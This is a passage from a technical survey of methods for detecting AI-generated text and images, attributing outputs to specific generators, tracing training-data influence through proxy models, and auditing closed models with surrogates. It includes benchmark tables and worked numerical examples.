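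Wang and colleagues also compared scoring by a small, unrelated Qwen model with scoring by the target itself, which a surrogate is meant to approximate. RelPPR is their own detector. The entropy detector measures only the scoring model's uncertainty about each next token.

| Detector | Average AUROC, Qwen model scoring | Average AUROC, target scoring |
|---|---|---|
| RelPPR | 0.871 | 0.727 |
| Entropy | 0.812 | 0.740 |
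| Log-probability | 0.772 | 0.838 |
| Binoculars | 0.599 | 0.900 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.588 | 0.760 |

The second column leaves out Mistral Small 4, but leaving it out of the first too would change no figure by much more than 0.03. Binoculars gains 0.3 from a perfect match, so a good fit could still help it a lot. RelPPR and entropy do worse with the target than with the unrelated model. Fast-DetectGPT can also fail with a perfect match, since its AUROC on Gemma 4's text was 0.466 when Gemma 4 was the scoring model. The study includes no surrogate fitted to its target, so it doesn't show how much of the potential gain DALD's procedure would deliver on these models.

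### Detectors that tolerate mismatch

RelPPR relies on the rise and fall of uncertainty along a passage. A generator tends to alternate between predictable stretches and a few open choices, for example after "however", while human writers spread information more evenly. The detector computes the scoring model's entropy h at each token and finds the local peaks. A peak's prominence is its height above the surrounding low points:

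prominence = h − max(lowest entropy to the left, lowest entropy to the right)

Each side extends to the nearest point higher than the peak, or to the end of the text. The score is the sum of the prominences divided by the sum of all the entropies. A spiky passage with entropies of 0.2, 1.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 has prominences of 1.6 and 0.6 and scores 2.2/3.4 = 0.65. A smoother passage with entropies of 0.9, 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 scores 0.6/5.0 = 0.12. Dividing by the total entropy makes the score depend on the curve's shape rather than its height, and the height varies more between scoring models.

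RelPPR had the highest AUROC with seven of nine scoring models, but it can still perform poorly with a badly chosen one. With Falcon-7B, the best scorer for Fast-DetectGPT, its AUROC was only 0.602. On biomedical answers of about 30 words, its AUROC was 0.563, close to chance.

Chen and Khisti (2026), in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, use changes from one token to the next in a different way. They observed that generated text tends to return to a very predictable token straight after a surprising one. Their detector, SurpMark, works as follows:

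1. Compute each token's surprisal under a fixed proxy model, usually GPT-2 Large.
2. Sort the surprisals into six or seven levels, from predictable to highly surprising.
3. Count how often each level follows each other level, and turn the counts into a table of transition probabilities.
4. Compare this table with one from known human text and one from known machine text.

The comparison uses a weighted form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their mixture. Suppose a predictable token follows a surprising one 80% of the time in the machine reference, 60% in the human reference and 75% in the passage under test. With equal weights, the passage's divergence from the machine reference is 0.0018 and its divergence from the human reference is 0.0129. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.011, which suggests that a machine wrote the passage.

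On text from GPT-5-Chat, OpenAI's 2025 chat model, SurpMark's AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.434 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.497 for Binoculars. It scored 0.785 on GPT-4.1-mini and 0.751 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the older detectors were closer behind. These scores are well below the 0.98 and above that DALD reported for GPT-4, though the two papers used different models and mostly different texts. SurpMark also needs samples, and in these tests it used 300 passages from the target and 300 human ones as references. It builds a table from them instead of training a surrogate. The table can come from another subject, and with references from a different kind of writing, SurpMark's AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.88.

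*RepreGuard* (2025) uses the surrogate's internal activations instead of its probabilities. The method records how the activations differ between paired machine and human texts, extracts the main direction of difference in each layer, and scores new text by its projection on those directions. Its average AUROC was 0.949, about 0.06 above Binoculars, but the machine text came from 2023-era systems such as ChatGPT and Claude Instant.

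Other researchers keep the existing score and try to reduce its noise. In *Beyond Raw Detection Scores*, Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar detection scores and that the first few scores in a passage fluctuate widely. Before combining the scores, they move each token's score closer to its neighbours' and give the early scores less weight. This adds only a two-by-two matrix of parameters to a detector, and they report better detection of text from unfamiliar generators.

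*Glimpse* (2024) avoids a surrogate by estimating the part of the target's next-token distribution that its interface doesn't return, then applying Fast-DetectGPT. The interface must return at least some log-probabilities, and those of the newest closed models mostly don't.

### Edited and mixed text

Detectors also need to work on text that has been changed after a model wrote it. Zeng and colleagues found that detectors with fitted surrogates did better on heavily edited GPT-4 answers than detectors with unfitted surrogates did on the unedited originals. Wang and colleagues found that RelPPR had the highest AUROC of the detectors they tested on automatically reworded text, though this test covered only one generator and one rewording tool.

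On passages that mixed human and machine sentences, SurpMark's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.94, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for Fast-DetectGPT. On reworded text it exceeded 0.99, which is suspicious because it is higher than on most untouched text. Chen and Khisti describe these passages as reworded versions of the reference texts themselves, so the overlap may have made the task easier.

### From AUROC to false accusations

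The probability that a flagged text is machine-written depends on the cut-off and on how common machine-written text is, so the AUROC alone doesn't give it. Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts come from a machine, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. It flags 450 of the 500 machine texts and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about 17% of the flagged texts are human. If half of the texts came from machines, about 1% of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

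Measured detectors often do much worse. The last column below applies each detector's published error rates to a collection that is 5% machine-made:

| Detector and test | Machine-made items caught | Human or real items flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT stories | 87% | 1% | 18% |
| SurpMark, GPT-3.5 Turbo text | 47% | 5% | 67% |
| SurpMark, Claude Instant text | 34% | 5% | 74% |
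| Image recovery, unfitted surrogate | 95% | 47.9% | 91% |
| Image recovery, fitted surrogate | 95% | 23.6% | 83% |

SurpMark had an AUROC of 0.81 in both tests, but at the same false-alarm rate it detected 47% of one model's text and 34% of the other's. Fine-tuning halved the image detector's false positives, but at the cut-off used, more than four in five flagged images would still be real. The 87% figure for Fast-DetectGPT is also uncertain, because the same paper's introduction gives 80%.

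Small test sets make low false-alarm rates hard to verify. Zeng and colleagues typically used 150 human texts per test, as did Chen and Khisti, so each false alarm adds 0.67 percentage points to the measured rate. A detector with no false alarms on 150 texts could still wrongly flag up to 2% of human texts, at 95% confidence. The risk of a false flag also grows with repeated checks. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of essays and its errors are independent, a student who submits 20 honest essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag.

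False alarms also affect some writers more than others. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that detectors more often flag the work of non-native English speakers, and suggest correcting this with scoring models trained on more varied text. Wang and colleagues found that human prose dense with technical terms shows the same sharp swings in entropy as machine text. Chen and Khisti warn that human texts in the proxy model's training data may look machine-like, which could put well-known published writing at particular risk. The last two papers, both from 2026, advise against using a detector's score as the only evidence of misconduct.

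## Naming the generator behind an output

Source attribution means identifying which generator wrote a text, which is harder than detecting that a machine wrote it. A direct way to attempt it is to fit a surrogate to each candidate generator, compute the text's probability under each surrogate, and attribute the text to the generator whose surrogate gives the highest probability.

### Comparing likelihoods

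Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a probability for each candidate. For a text y and candidates M₁ to M_K,

P(M_i | y) = π_i · P(y | M_i) / Σ π_j · P(y | M_j), summed over all candidates j

The prior π_i is the probability, before reading the text, that M_i wrote it. The likelihood P(y | M_i) comes from the surrogate for M_i, which usually has to score the text without the prompt.

Suppose surrogates for three candidate generators give a text log-likelihoods of −900, −903 and −915, and the priors are equal. Relative to the first, the likelihoods are 1, e⁻³ (about 0.05) and e⁻¹⁵ (about 0.0000003). The first candidate therefore has a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%, the second about 5%, and the third almost zero.

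That confidence rests on a lead of 3 nats out of 900, which a difference in priors can cancel. If the second generator produces 20 times as much text as the first, the two are about equally likely to be the source.

Leaving a generator off the list can cause a larger error. If a fourth model with the same prior would have given the text a log-probability of −895, adding it to the list cuts the first candidate's probability to 0.7%. The original calculation can't reveal the omission, because the formula makes the listed candidates' probabilities add up to 1 even if none of them wrote the text.

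Errors in the surrogates matter just as much. If the first surrogate overestimates the text's log-likelihood by 5 nats, the true value under the first generator is −905, and the second candidate becomes the most likely source, with a probability of 88%. An error of 5 nats over 500 tokens is only 0.01 nats per token.

It helps to build the surrogates on the same base model, because errors they all share cancel out. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama model families. Its method, ATLAS, freezes one open model and gives each family a LoRA correction B_k·A, where all the families share A and each has its own B_k. Each correction is trained only to predict its own family's text, not to tell the families apart.

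ATLAS also compares the likelihoods differently, because a lead of 3 nats can come from one odd token. If one surrogate gives a token a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.00002, that token alone adds 9.2 nats to the first surrogate's lead. ATLAS instead takes the ratio of the two probabilities at each token and counts any ratio above 1 as 1. The first surrogate then scores 1 on that token and the second scores about 0, however extreme the difference, and ATLAS averages the scores over the text.

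Ko and colleagues trained on about 150,000 machine-written texts, using only the oldest of four versions from each family. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%:

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects and model versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New subjects | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New subjects and new versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

The last row is closest to real use, where companies keep updating their models and nobody controls the subject. In that row, one attribution in four is wrong, even though the true family is always on the list.

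Wong and colleagues also compared likelihoods, but they used a separate retrieval store for each candidate instead of training separately for each. They averaged 84% accuracy among four language models.

### What generators have in common

Much of what a surrogate learns may not be specific to its target. Zeng and colleagues fitted one surrogate to GPT-4 text alone and another to Claude 3 text, then used both to separate Claude 3 text from human writing. The AUROCs were:

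| Llama-2-7B surrogate | Biomedical answers | News | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfitted | 0.8877 | 0.9143 | 0.9248 |
| Fitted to GPT-4 | 0.9875 | 0.9993 | 0.9977 |
| Fitted to Claude 3 | 0.9942 | 0.9994 | 0.9993 |

Text from another company's model produced at least 94% of the improvement that Claude's own text did. The scores are too close to 1 to show how much the two surrogates differ. But this result, like the GPT-4 surrogate's success on other GPT versions, suggests that fitting mostly gives a surrogate the features that chat models share.

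Suppose that fitting a surrogate to GPT-4 text raises the log-probability it assigns to a Claude answer by 40 nats, that fitting it to Claude text raises it by 43, and that neither changes the log-probability of a human answer. Either surrogate then gives a detector at least 40 nats to distinguish the Claude answer from the human one, so one surrogate can help detect text from many generators, including some that don't exist yet. Attribution depends on the difference between the two surrogates, which is only 3 nats, while each surrogate's own errors remain as large as before. Someone who checked only the GPT-4 surrogate would see a high score and might wrongly name GPT-4 as the generator.

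Existing detection scores are poor at naming a source. When Ko and colleagues used the Fast-DetectGPT score to choose among the five families, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 99.7% for ATLAS on the same texts.

Images show a similar overlap. Bai and colleagues used Guided Diffusion, without fine-tuning, for the recovery step of their mask-and-recover test. The AUROC was 97.2% on Guided Diffusion's own images, 85.7% on GLIDE's and 76.5% on DALL-E's. The drop suggests that recovery depends partly on which generator made the image, but the test still usually ranked GLIDE's images above real ones as likely fakes, even though Guided Diffusion had not made them.

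The paper's title concerns where liability lies, and the paper defines its task as deciding whether a given model produced an image. But all of these tests compare generated images with real ones. To establish which generator is liable, the researchers would have to test whether the score separates Guided Diffusion's images from GLIDE's.

### Learning the differences directly

A classifier trained on outputs from several generators only has to learn how they differ. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned text-embedding models to recognise which language model wrote an answer, with very high accuracy. It also reports that the first few tokens of an answer were enough to do better than chance. Simple statistics can also work well. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a classifier that used short word sequences reached F1 scores of 0.936 for ChatGPT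 and 0.920 for Claude on one dataset.

Such classifiers can lose accuracy on new model versions because they can rely on any difference in the training data, including ones that disappear in the next version. The *Idiosyncrasies* method nearly matched ATLAS on familiar text but was 12 points behind on new versions.

Classifiers can very accurately identify which of a set of known generators made an image. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) cuts each picture into squares of 64 by 64 pixels, classifies every square with a small neural network and averages the results. Trained on 750 images per generator, this method reached 98.9% accuracy over 25 generators on one benchmark and 95.0% over 27 on another. Using a single square per image gave 91.9% on the first benchmark.

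The classifier relies mainly on fine texture rather than on what the picture shows. Livne and colleagues showed this by combining the coarse content of a photograph with the fine texture of a generated image. As they strengthened the texture, the classifier increasingly named the generator that had produced the texture. The experiment also shows how someone could get an image attributed to a generator that didn't make it, though they did not test deliberate attacks.

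Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model Generated This Image?*, address the case where an investigator has only a few images from the target generator. They start from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and train it to separate those images from ordinary photographs. With 50 images from Stable Diffusion, the AUROC against seven other generators averaged 0.955. With ten images from DALL·E 3, it was 0.975.

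These tests compare one generator with another, which the mask-and-recover tests do not. But separating pairs is easier than choosing from a long list, and training to tell generated images from photographs again rewards learning what generators share. When Livne and colleagues ran this method on their 25 generators, its accuracy was 8.6%, compared with 4% for guessing.

Li, Qian and Zhang (2024), in *Regeneration Based Training-free Attribution of Fake Images*, identify the generator behind a picture without training. They recover a likely prompt with a captioning model, generate up to 100 new pictures with each candidate generator, and choose the candidate whose pictures most resemble the disputed one. Accuracy with the true prompt was 97.2% among three generators and 95.7% among four, but it fell to 88.2% and 79.9% with a recovered prompt. Adding a candidate requires no training data,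 but every disputed picture requires new images from every candidate.

Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, tried to fool a published attribution classifier that had correctly identified the source of 98.4% of images from 12 face generators. With full knowledge of the classifier, they could change its attribution for every image it had classified correctly, and in 99% of cases make it attribute the image to a generator of their choice.

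Their alternative keeps part of the test secret. For each candidate generator, a private key selects 32 of an image's 196,608 colour values, and a small network learns to predict them from the whole image. The method names the candidate whose network makes the smallest errors as the source. As before, each candidate has one fitted model, but the comparison uses prediction error instead of likelihood. The method was right on 99.2% of images, and attackers without the key changed its answer only 0.5% of the time. Attackers who knew all 32 positions succeeded 69% of the time.

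### Generators missing from the list

Several of these methods always name one of their candidates, even if none of them made the disputed output. ATLAS chooses the family with the highest score, and the regeneration method chooses the candidate that produces the most similar pictures. Li and colleagues describe their method as suited to open-world attribution because candidates are easy to add, but this helps only once someone knows which generator to add.

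The simplest remedy is to give no answer when confidence is low. Liu and colleagues assign an image to "others" if no candidate generator's score passes a threshold. Their method's accuracy fell from 77% with two candidates to 67% with six.

Livne and colleagues trained their classifier on 17 generators and tested whether it would reject images from ten others. They set the cut-off to keep 95% of images from the known generators, and repeated the test with different sets held out:

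| Unlisted generator | Images correctly rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Four fine-tuned versions of SDXL | 8–37% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

These figures don't support the paper's claim that the classifier reliably flags unseen generators. The classifier confidently attributed nearly all of DALL·E 3's images to some other generator. Its results on the fine-tuned versions of SDXL are easier to explain, since those versions inherit the texture of related models it was trained to recognize.

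*Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) argues that adding an "unknown" class mainly protects accuracy on the known generators. It proposes also training the classifier on unlabelled images from the wild, so that the training data includes output from unfamiliar generators.

Another option is to test whether an image came from one claimed source, without listing the other possible sources. Yao and Juarez tested this on six versions of the face generator StyleGAN2 that differed only in how much data they were trained on and how that data was augmented. For each version, they fitted a secret-pixel network to its images alone and used it to reject images from the other five. The AUROC averaged 99.3%. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of genuine images, the networks wrongly accepted 2.2% of the others. At these rates, if only 1% of the images submitted under a claimed source were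 genuine, about 70% of the accepted images would come from other sources. Yao and Juarez recommend the method for auditing a limited set of known generators rather than for tracing images across the internet.

An investigator with many outputs from one source can judge them together. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether most of a set of code samples came from a particular model, using the probabilities the model assigns to them. For a closed model, an outsider would have to get those probabilities from a surrogate. Random errors average out over more samples, but an error that always favours the same candidate accumulates. A bias of 5 nats per sample becomes 500 nats over 100 samples, so adding samples can make the verdict more certain even when it is no more accurate.

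### When a copy wrote the text

A good surrogate makes it harder to name the generator behind an output, because its own outputs resemble the target's. Suppose a surrogate writes a text with a log-likelihood of −901 under the surrogate, −900 under the target and −915 under an unrelated model. If the investigator doesn't know that the surrogate exists, the target's probability comes out above 99.9999%. Adding the surrogate to the list of candidates lowers this to 73%, but the investigator would still wrongly pick the target as the most likely source.

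Better likelihoods can't fully solve the problem of telling a target generator from a close copy. If the total variation distance between their output distributions is 0.1, no method can identify which one wrote a single output more than 55% of the time, given equal priors. Longer or more numerous outputs contain more evidence, but a likelihood comparison can use it only if the error in its surrogate for the target is smaller than the difference between the target and the copy. This condition may fail because the copy's maker may have used the same fitting procedure with far more data.

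Ko and colleagues found direct evidence that student models carry their teacher's style. They applied ATLAS to publicly available models trained on the outputs of known teachers, and it identified the right teacher every time, even when students of the same teacher had different base models. They present this as a way to identify the source of a distilled model. However, a text that ATLAS attributes to Claude could also come from a model that somebody else trained on Claude's answers, in which case Anthropic would be wrongly blamed for it.

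Image copies may be easier to tell apart, because an image's fine texture depends heavily on the generator's components. HiDream reuses the Flux family's autoencoder (the part that turns a compressed encoding into pixels), and Livne and colleagues found that its images resemble that family's. A surrogate made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on DALL·E 3's images might therefore imitate DALL·E 3's style but keep Stable Diffusion's texture. None of these studies tested such a surrogate. The six StyleGAN2 versions were closely related, but all were trained on photographs rather than on one another's output.

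## Tracing training data through a proxy model

Knowing which generator produced a sentence doesn't reveal whose writing it learned from. Training-data attribution approaches this through a counterfactual: how would the output have changed if the developer had left a particular example out of the training set? For a training example z and an output q, the leave-one-out influence is

influence of z on q = (loss on q after training without z) − (loss on q after training with z)

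The loss on q is its negative log-probability. Suppose a model's loss on completing "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" is 0.22, and would have been 0.25 without one encyclopedia article in its training data. That article's influence is 0.03.

Deleting a training example requires retraining the model, unlike deleting part of a prompt for input attribution. Even the developer can't practically retrain the model for every example.

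The counterfactual also has to specify exactly what changes in the training data. If three websites carry the same sentence, deleting one may not change the output, even though deleting all three would. Giving an example extra weight is also not equivalent to removing it. On a standard set of small photographs, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found almost no correlation between the rankings these two changes produce (−0.05 and 0.06).

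### Estimating influence from gradients

Researchers usually estimate influence from gradients instead of retraining. One training step on z moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where L is the loss and η is the learning rate. The loss on q then changes by roughly

−η · ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

If the loss gradients for q and z point in similar directions, training on z makes q more likely. In a model with two weights, gradients of (3, 1) for q and (2, 0) for z have a dot product of 6, so a training step on z with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on q by about 0.06.

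Influence functions add a correction for the rest of the training data:

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. TRAK, a widely used method, compresses the gradients, applies a similar correction and averages the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

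Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the influence formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do. The estimates therefore need checking against retrained models. The usual check is the Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS):

1. Draw random subsets of the training data and retrain the target model on each.
2. Record each retrained model's output or loss on q.
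3. Predict these results by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the results.

If the predictions rank four subsets 1, 2, 3, 4 and the results rank them 2, 1, 3, 4, the LDS is 0.8. A score of 0 means the predictions are useless. Even a perfect method would score below 1, because two training runs on the same data give slightly different models.

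### A proxy is not a fitted surrogate

A closed interface doesn't return gradients, so researchers compute them on a proxy, a model they train on the same data as the target. The surrogates in earlier sections learned from the target's outputs instead. If the target's training data included a certain novel, a proxy learns from the novel itself, while a surrogate learns only from the novel's effect on the target's answers. Someone could still compute the surrogate's gradient on the novel and get a score, but they would also get a score for a novel the developer had never used.

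Training a proxy requires the candidate training set, which outsiders usually lack. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial services don't disclose their training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that outsiders have the full set, partly because disclosure rules such as the European Union's AI Act are spreading. But the Act requires a summary of the data, which isn't enough to train a proxy.

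### The proxy's design matters more than its outputs

Zhang and colleagues computed TRAK scores on a range of proxies and checked them against 50 retrained versions of each target. Their first target was ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on 5,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They trained each proxy on the same pictures, once from scratch and once with distillation, which also pushed its output probabilities towards the target's.

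| Proxy for ResNet-9 | Size relative to target | LDS from scratch | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, same design | 1.00 | 0.3235 | 0.3316 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.3242 | 0.3338 |
| ResNet-9, narrower | 0.25 | 0.2835 | 0.3124 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.2773 | 0.2695 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.2118 | 0.2077 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.1367 | 0.1181 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.0994 | 0.1050 |
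| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.0541 | 0.0541 |
| Three-layer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.0515 | 0.0661 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy should come from the target's architecture family and that its size matters less. The table only partly supports this. ResNet-18 belongs to the same broad family as ResNet-9, yet it scored less than half as much as TinyResNet, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters.

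Extra depth also hurt when the target was a six-layer Music Transformer, which generates piano music. Proxies with six and three layers scored 0.458 and 0.448, but one with nine layers scored 0.287. All the proxies for a given target were trained for the same number of passes over the data, so the deeper ones may have needed a different training schedule. Either way, an outsider who knows only that the target is a transformer could choose a poor proxy.

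When the target was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, a proxy of the same design scored only 0.169. DistilGPT2, which is two thirds as large, scored 0.165, and a three-million-parameter model scored 0.104.

Distillation made little difference. Across the three targets, it raised the LDS of eight proxies, lowered that of six and left one unchanged. ResNet-18 gained 0.0056, which is less than the gap between the two scores, 0.1689 and 0.1613, that the paper reports for what appears to be the same GPT-2 experiment. The researchers tested only distilled proxies whose outputs had moved closer to the target's, so failed distillation doesn't explain the result. The proxies also had the original training data and the target's full output probabilities, which someone fitting a surrogate to text alone would lack.

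A proxy may not need to be trained on the examples it scores. Before fine-tuning on the Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had an LDS of 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 it had afterward. Much of the score may therefore reflect similarities between texts that almost any language model would detect, rather than what the target learned from each text.

### Why similar outputs can hide different gradients

Two models can agree on every input and still have different gradients. Suppose both take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and return their sum. Model A computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1. Model B computes a·b·x₁ + c·d·x₂, with a = b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0.5. For the query (1, 1), the dot products between the output gradients are:

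| Training example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 8.5 |

If the models' errors on the two examples are equal, the first example matters more in model A and the second matters more in model B. The Hessian correction would remove this disagreement, because A and B can represent exactly the same functions. It may not do so for ResNet-9 and ResNet-18, which could fit the same pictures in different ways.

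Matching outputs also shows only how the target behaves after training on its actual data, but attribution is about how it would have behaved after training on different data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows that someone can train a model to have influence scores of their choosing and nearly the same test accuracy as an honestly trained model.

### When small models predict large ones

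Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) had more success with proxies. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, they trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and recorded their losses on six tests. Across datasets, the losses of a 57-million-parameter model closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less compute. On some tests this held even when the small model's accuracy was no better than guessing. The match broke down on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, when the proxy used 370 times less compute.

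Zhang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that such small proxies can reproduce a large model's attribution results. But the 175-fold figure comes from replacing the whole training set, and the effect of doing that is much easier to predict than the effect of one example. Suppose each example from source A helps the target 1 unit more than its counterpart from source B, and the proxy's estimate of each difference is off by about 20 units. For one pair, the proxy would identify the more helpful example only slightly more often than chance. Over 10,000 pairs, the differences add up to 10,000 units, while the errors, if independent, add up to only about 2,000.

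Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution of individual examples only on image classifiers, using ResNets of different widths. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the target. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results for narrower versions of ResNet-9. In both studies, the smaller proxies that worked had the target's basic design and training data, so neither result implies that a surrogate fitted to the target's outputs would work.

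The results were less encouraging when the researchers used proxies to select individual training examples for language models. The selected data always beat random data, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the target's.

Even comparisons of whole datasets can depend on how the proxy is trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 datasets with a small GPT-2 model and with a one-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each dataset. At a standard learning rate, the rankings disagreed badly. At a much lower one, their correlation exceeded 0.95. The explanation lies in the term that the simple gradient estimate leaves out:

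change in loss ≈ −η · (gradient alignment) + (η²/2) · (curvature term)

Suppose one dataset has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature term of 60, and a second has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature term of 10. At η = 0.001, the first dataset lowers the loss more (0.00097 against 0.00080). At η = 0.01, the second lowers it more (0.0075 against 0.0070).

The influence of individual training examples carries over only partly between language models. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declines unanswerable questions. Two OLMo2 models, with one and seven billion parameters, shared 41.5% of their 1,600 most helpful examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But deleting supposedly influential examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, so the overlap doesn't establish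 that either ranking was right. Rewriting the answers in those examples changed behaviour much more, and the small model's ranking was useful for choosing which examples to rewrite for other models.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice. For car advice, the correlation between different models' influence scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated runs of one model. For career and educational advice, the correlation between different models was sometimes negative. Filtering the data by the target model's own scores generally worked better than filtering by another model's.

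A proxy's size may affect what its scores measure. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) cites earlier evidence that influence in small models mostly reflects shared words, while in larger models it reflects more abstract similarities. A small proxy could therefore score a text by its wording when the target had learned from its ideas.

### Claims for payment and copyright

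An author can't use a proxy score to prove that a company trained on their book, because the score is calculated on the assumption that the book was in the training set. If the target model reproduced a long passage of the book word for word, that would be more direct evidence.

If the company has disclosed its data and model design, a proxy might help compare the contributions of large sources, such as a newspaper archive and a code collection. A proxy gives much weaker evidence about one author's share, because attribution is imprecise even with full access to the model. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models with and without the sentences that support particular facts, then checked whether influence functions found those sentences. At most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about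 two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one part.

Payments also depend on the size of the scores, which the LDS doesn't measure because it compares only their order. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time. Two attribution methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale roughly a thousandfold. In the paper's economic model, royalties based on these scores would beat a fixed fee for at most one of the 22 artists. They would beat it for none of the 100 artists in a second experiment, which used a model that writes melodies and harmonies. A proxy model would add its own errors to those of the attribution method.

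Another problem is that adding up scores for individual works often understates the influence of a whole collection. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each contributor's average effect across many possible groups of contributors. Its surrogate is a set of decision trees that predicts the value of each group, not an imitation of the image generator. The method needs the target generator itself and training data labelled by contributor.

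Developers also have some control over the result. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) found in *FU-AUTHOR* that ordinary post-training can shift attribution-based payments away from authors.

A generator's owner could avoid much of this guesswork by recording which works the system uses to make each output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) tested this approach for music by checking whether the recorded inputs shaped the results and whether outputs copied tracks missing from the records. Such copying was rare, but the paper recommends human review of any decision with serious consequences. Outsiders can't create these records, so they would depend on the owner to keep them and allow an audit.

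## Explaining and auditing a closed model through a surrogate

An auditor who can't inspect the inside of a closed model may instead inspect a surrogate that behaves like it. Finding out how the surrogate works doesn't establish how the target works, because two programs can give the same answers for different reasons.

Suppose a lender's hidden program rejects everyone from a certain district, while the auditor's surrogate rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000. In a test set of 1,000 applicants, everyone from the district earns less than that and everyone else earns more. The two programs make the same decision in all 1,000 cases, so the auditor reads the surrogate and reports that the lender looks only at income. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to move an applicant's address into or out of the district without changing the income, which would change the lender's decision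 but not the surrogate's.

Even if a surrogate matched its target on every possible input, that wouldn't show how the target works inside. Two programs can return the same sum of the numbers from 1 to n, though one adds them one by one and the other calculates n(n + 1)/2. An auditor can test whether an address affects decisions by submitting applications with the address changed, but needs evidence from inside the target to support a claim about how it computes its answers.

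### How far eleven models agreed

The main deletion test by Chlenski and colleagues used BoolQ, a benchmark of true-or-false questions about short passages, with 3,270 prompts. They call the r² between two models' log-odds prediction fidelity. Attribution fidelity is the r² between the changes in log-odds when they delete a segment of the prompt, usually a sentence. They also deleted single words and compared the models' internal attention:

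| Measurement on BoolQ | Median r² between models |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Effects of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of deleting a word | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| One model's attention against another's deletion effects | 0.002 |

Random variation explains little of the disagreement about sentences. Repeated runs of the same models showed that, even with this variation, r² could reach at least 0.913 for every pair. Two models can also agree for reasons unrelated to what a sentence says, for instance because deleting the question weakens any model's answer. Shuffling the effects among comparable segments, which leaves only this kind of agreement, gave an r² of 0.175. For passage sentences alone, r² was only 0.017 after shuffling, compared with 0.404 before, so the models did agree to some extent about the evidence.

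Attention is the weight a language model gives to each earlier token when processing text. Measuring it requires access to the model's parameters, so the attention comparison covers only the five open models that the researchers ran themselves. Those models attended to much the same sentences, but their attention barely predicted which sentences pushed an answer towards true or false, partly because attention is never negative, while an effect can go either way. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, average attention explained about 20% of the variation in their size, which is still far too little to treat similar attention as proof that two models reason alike.

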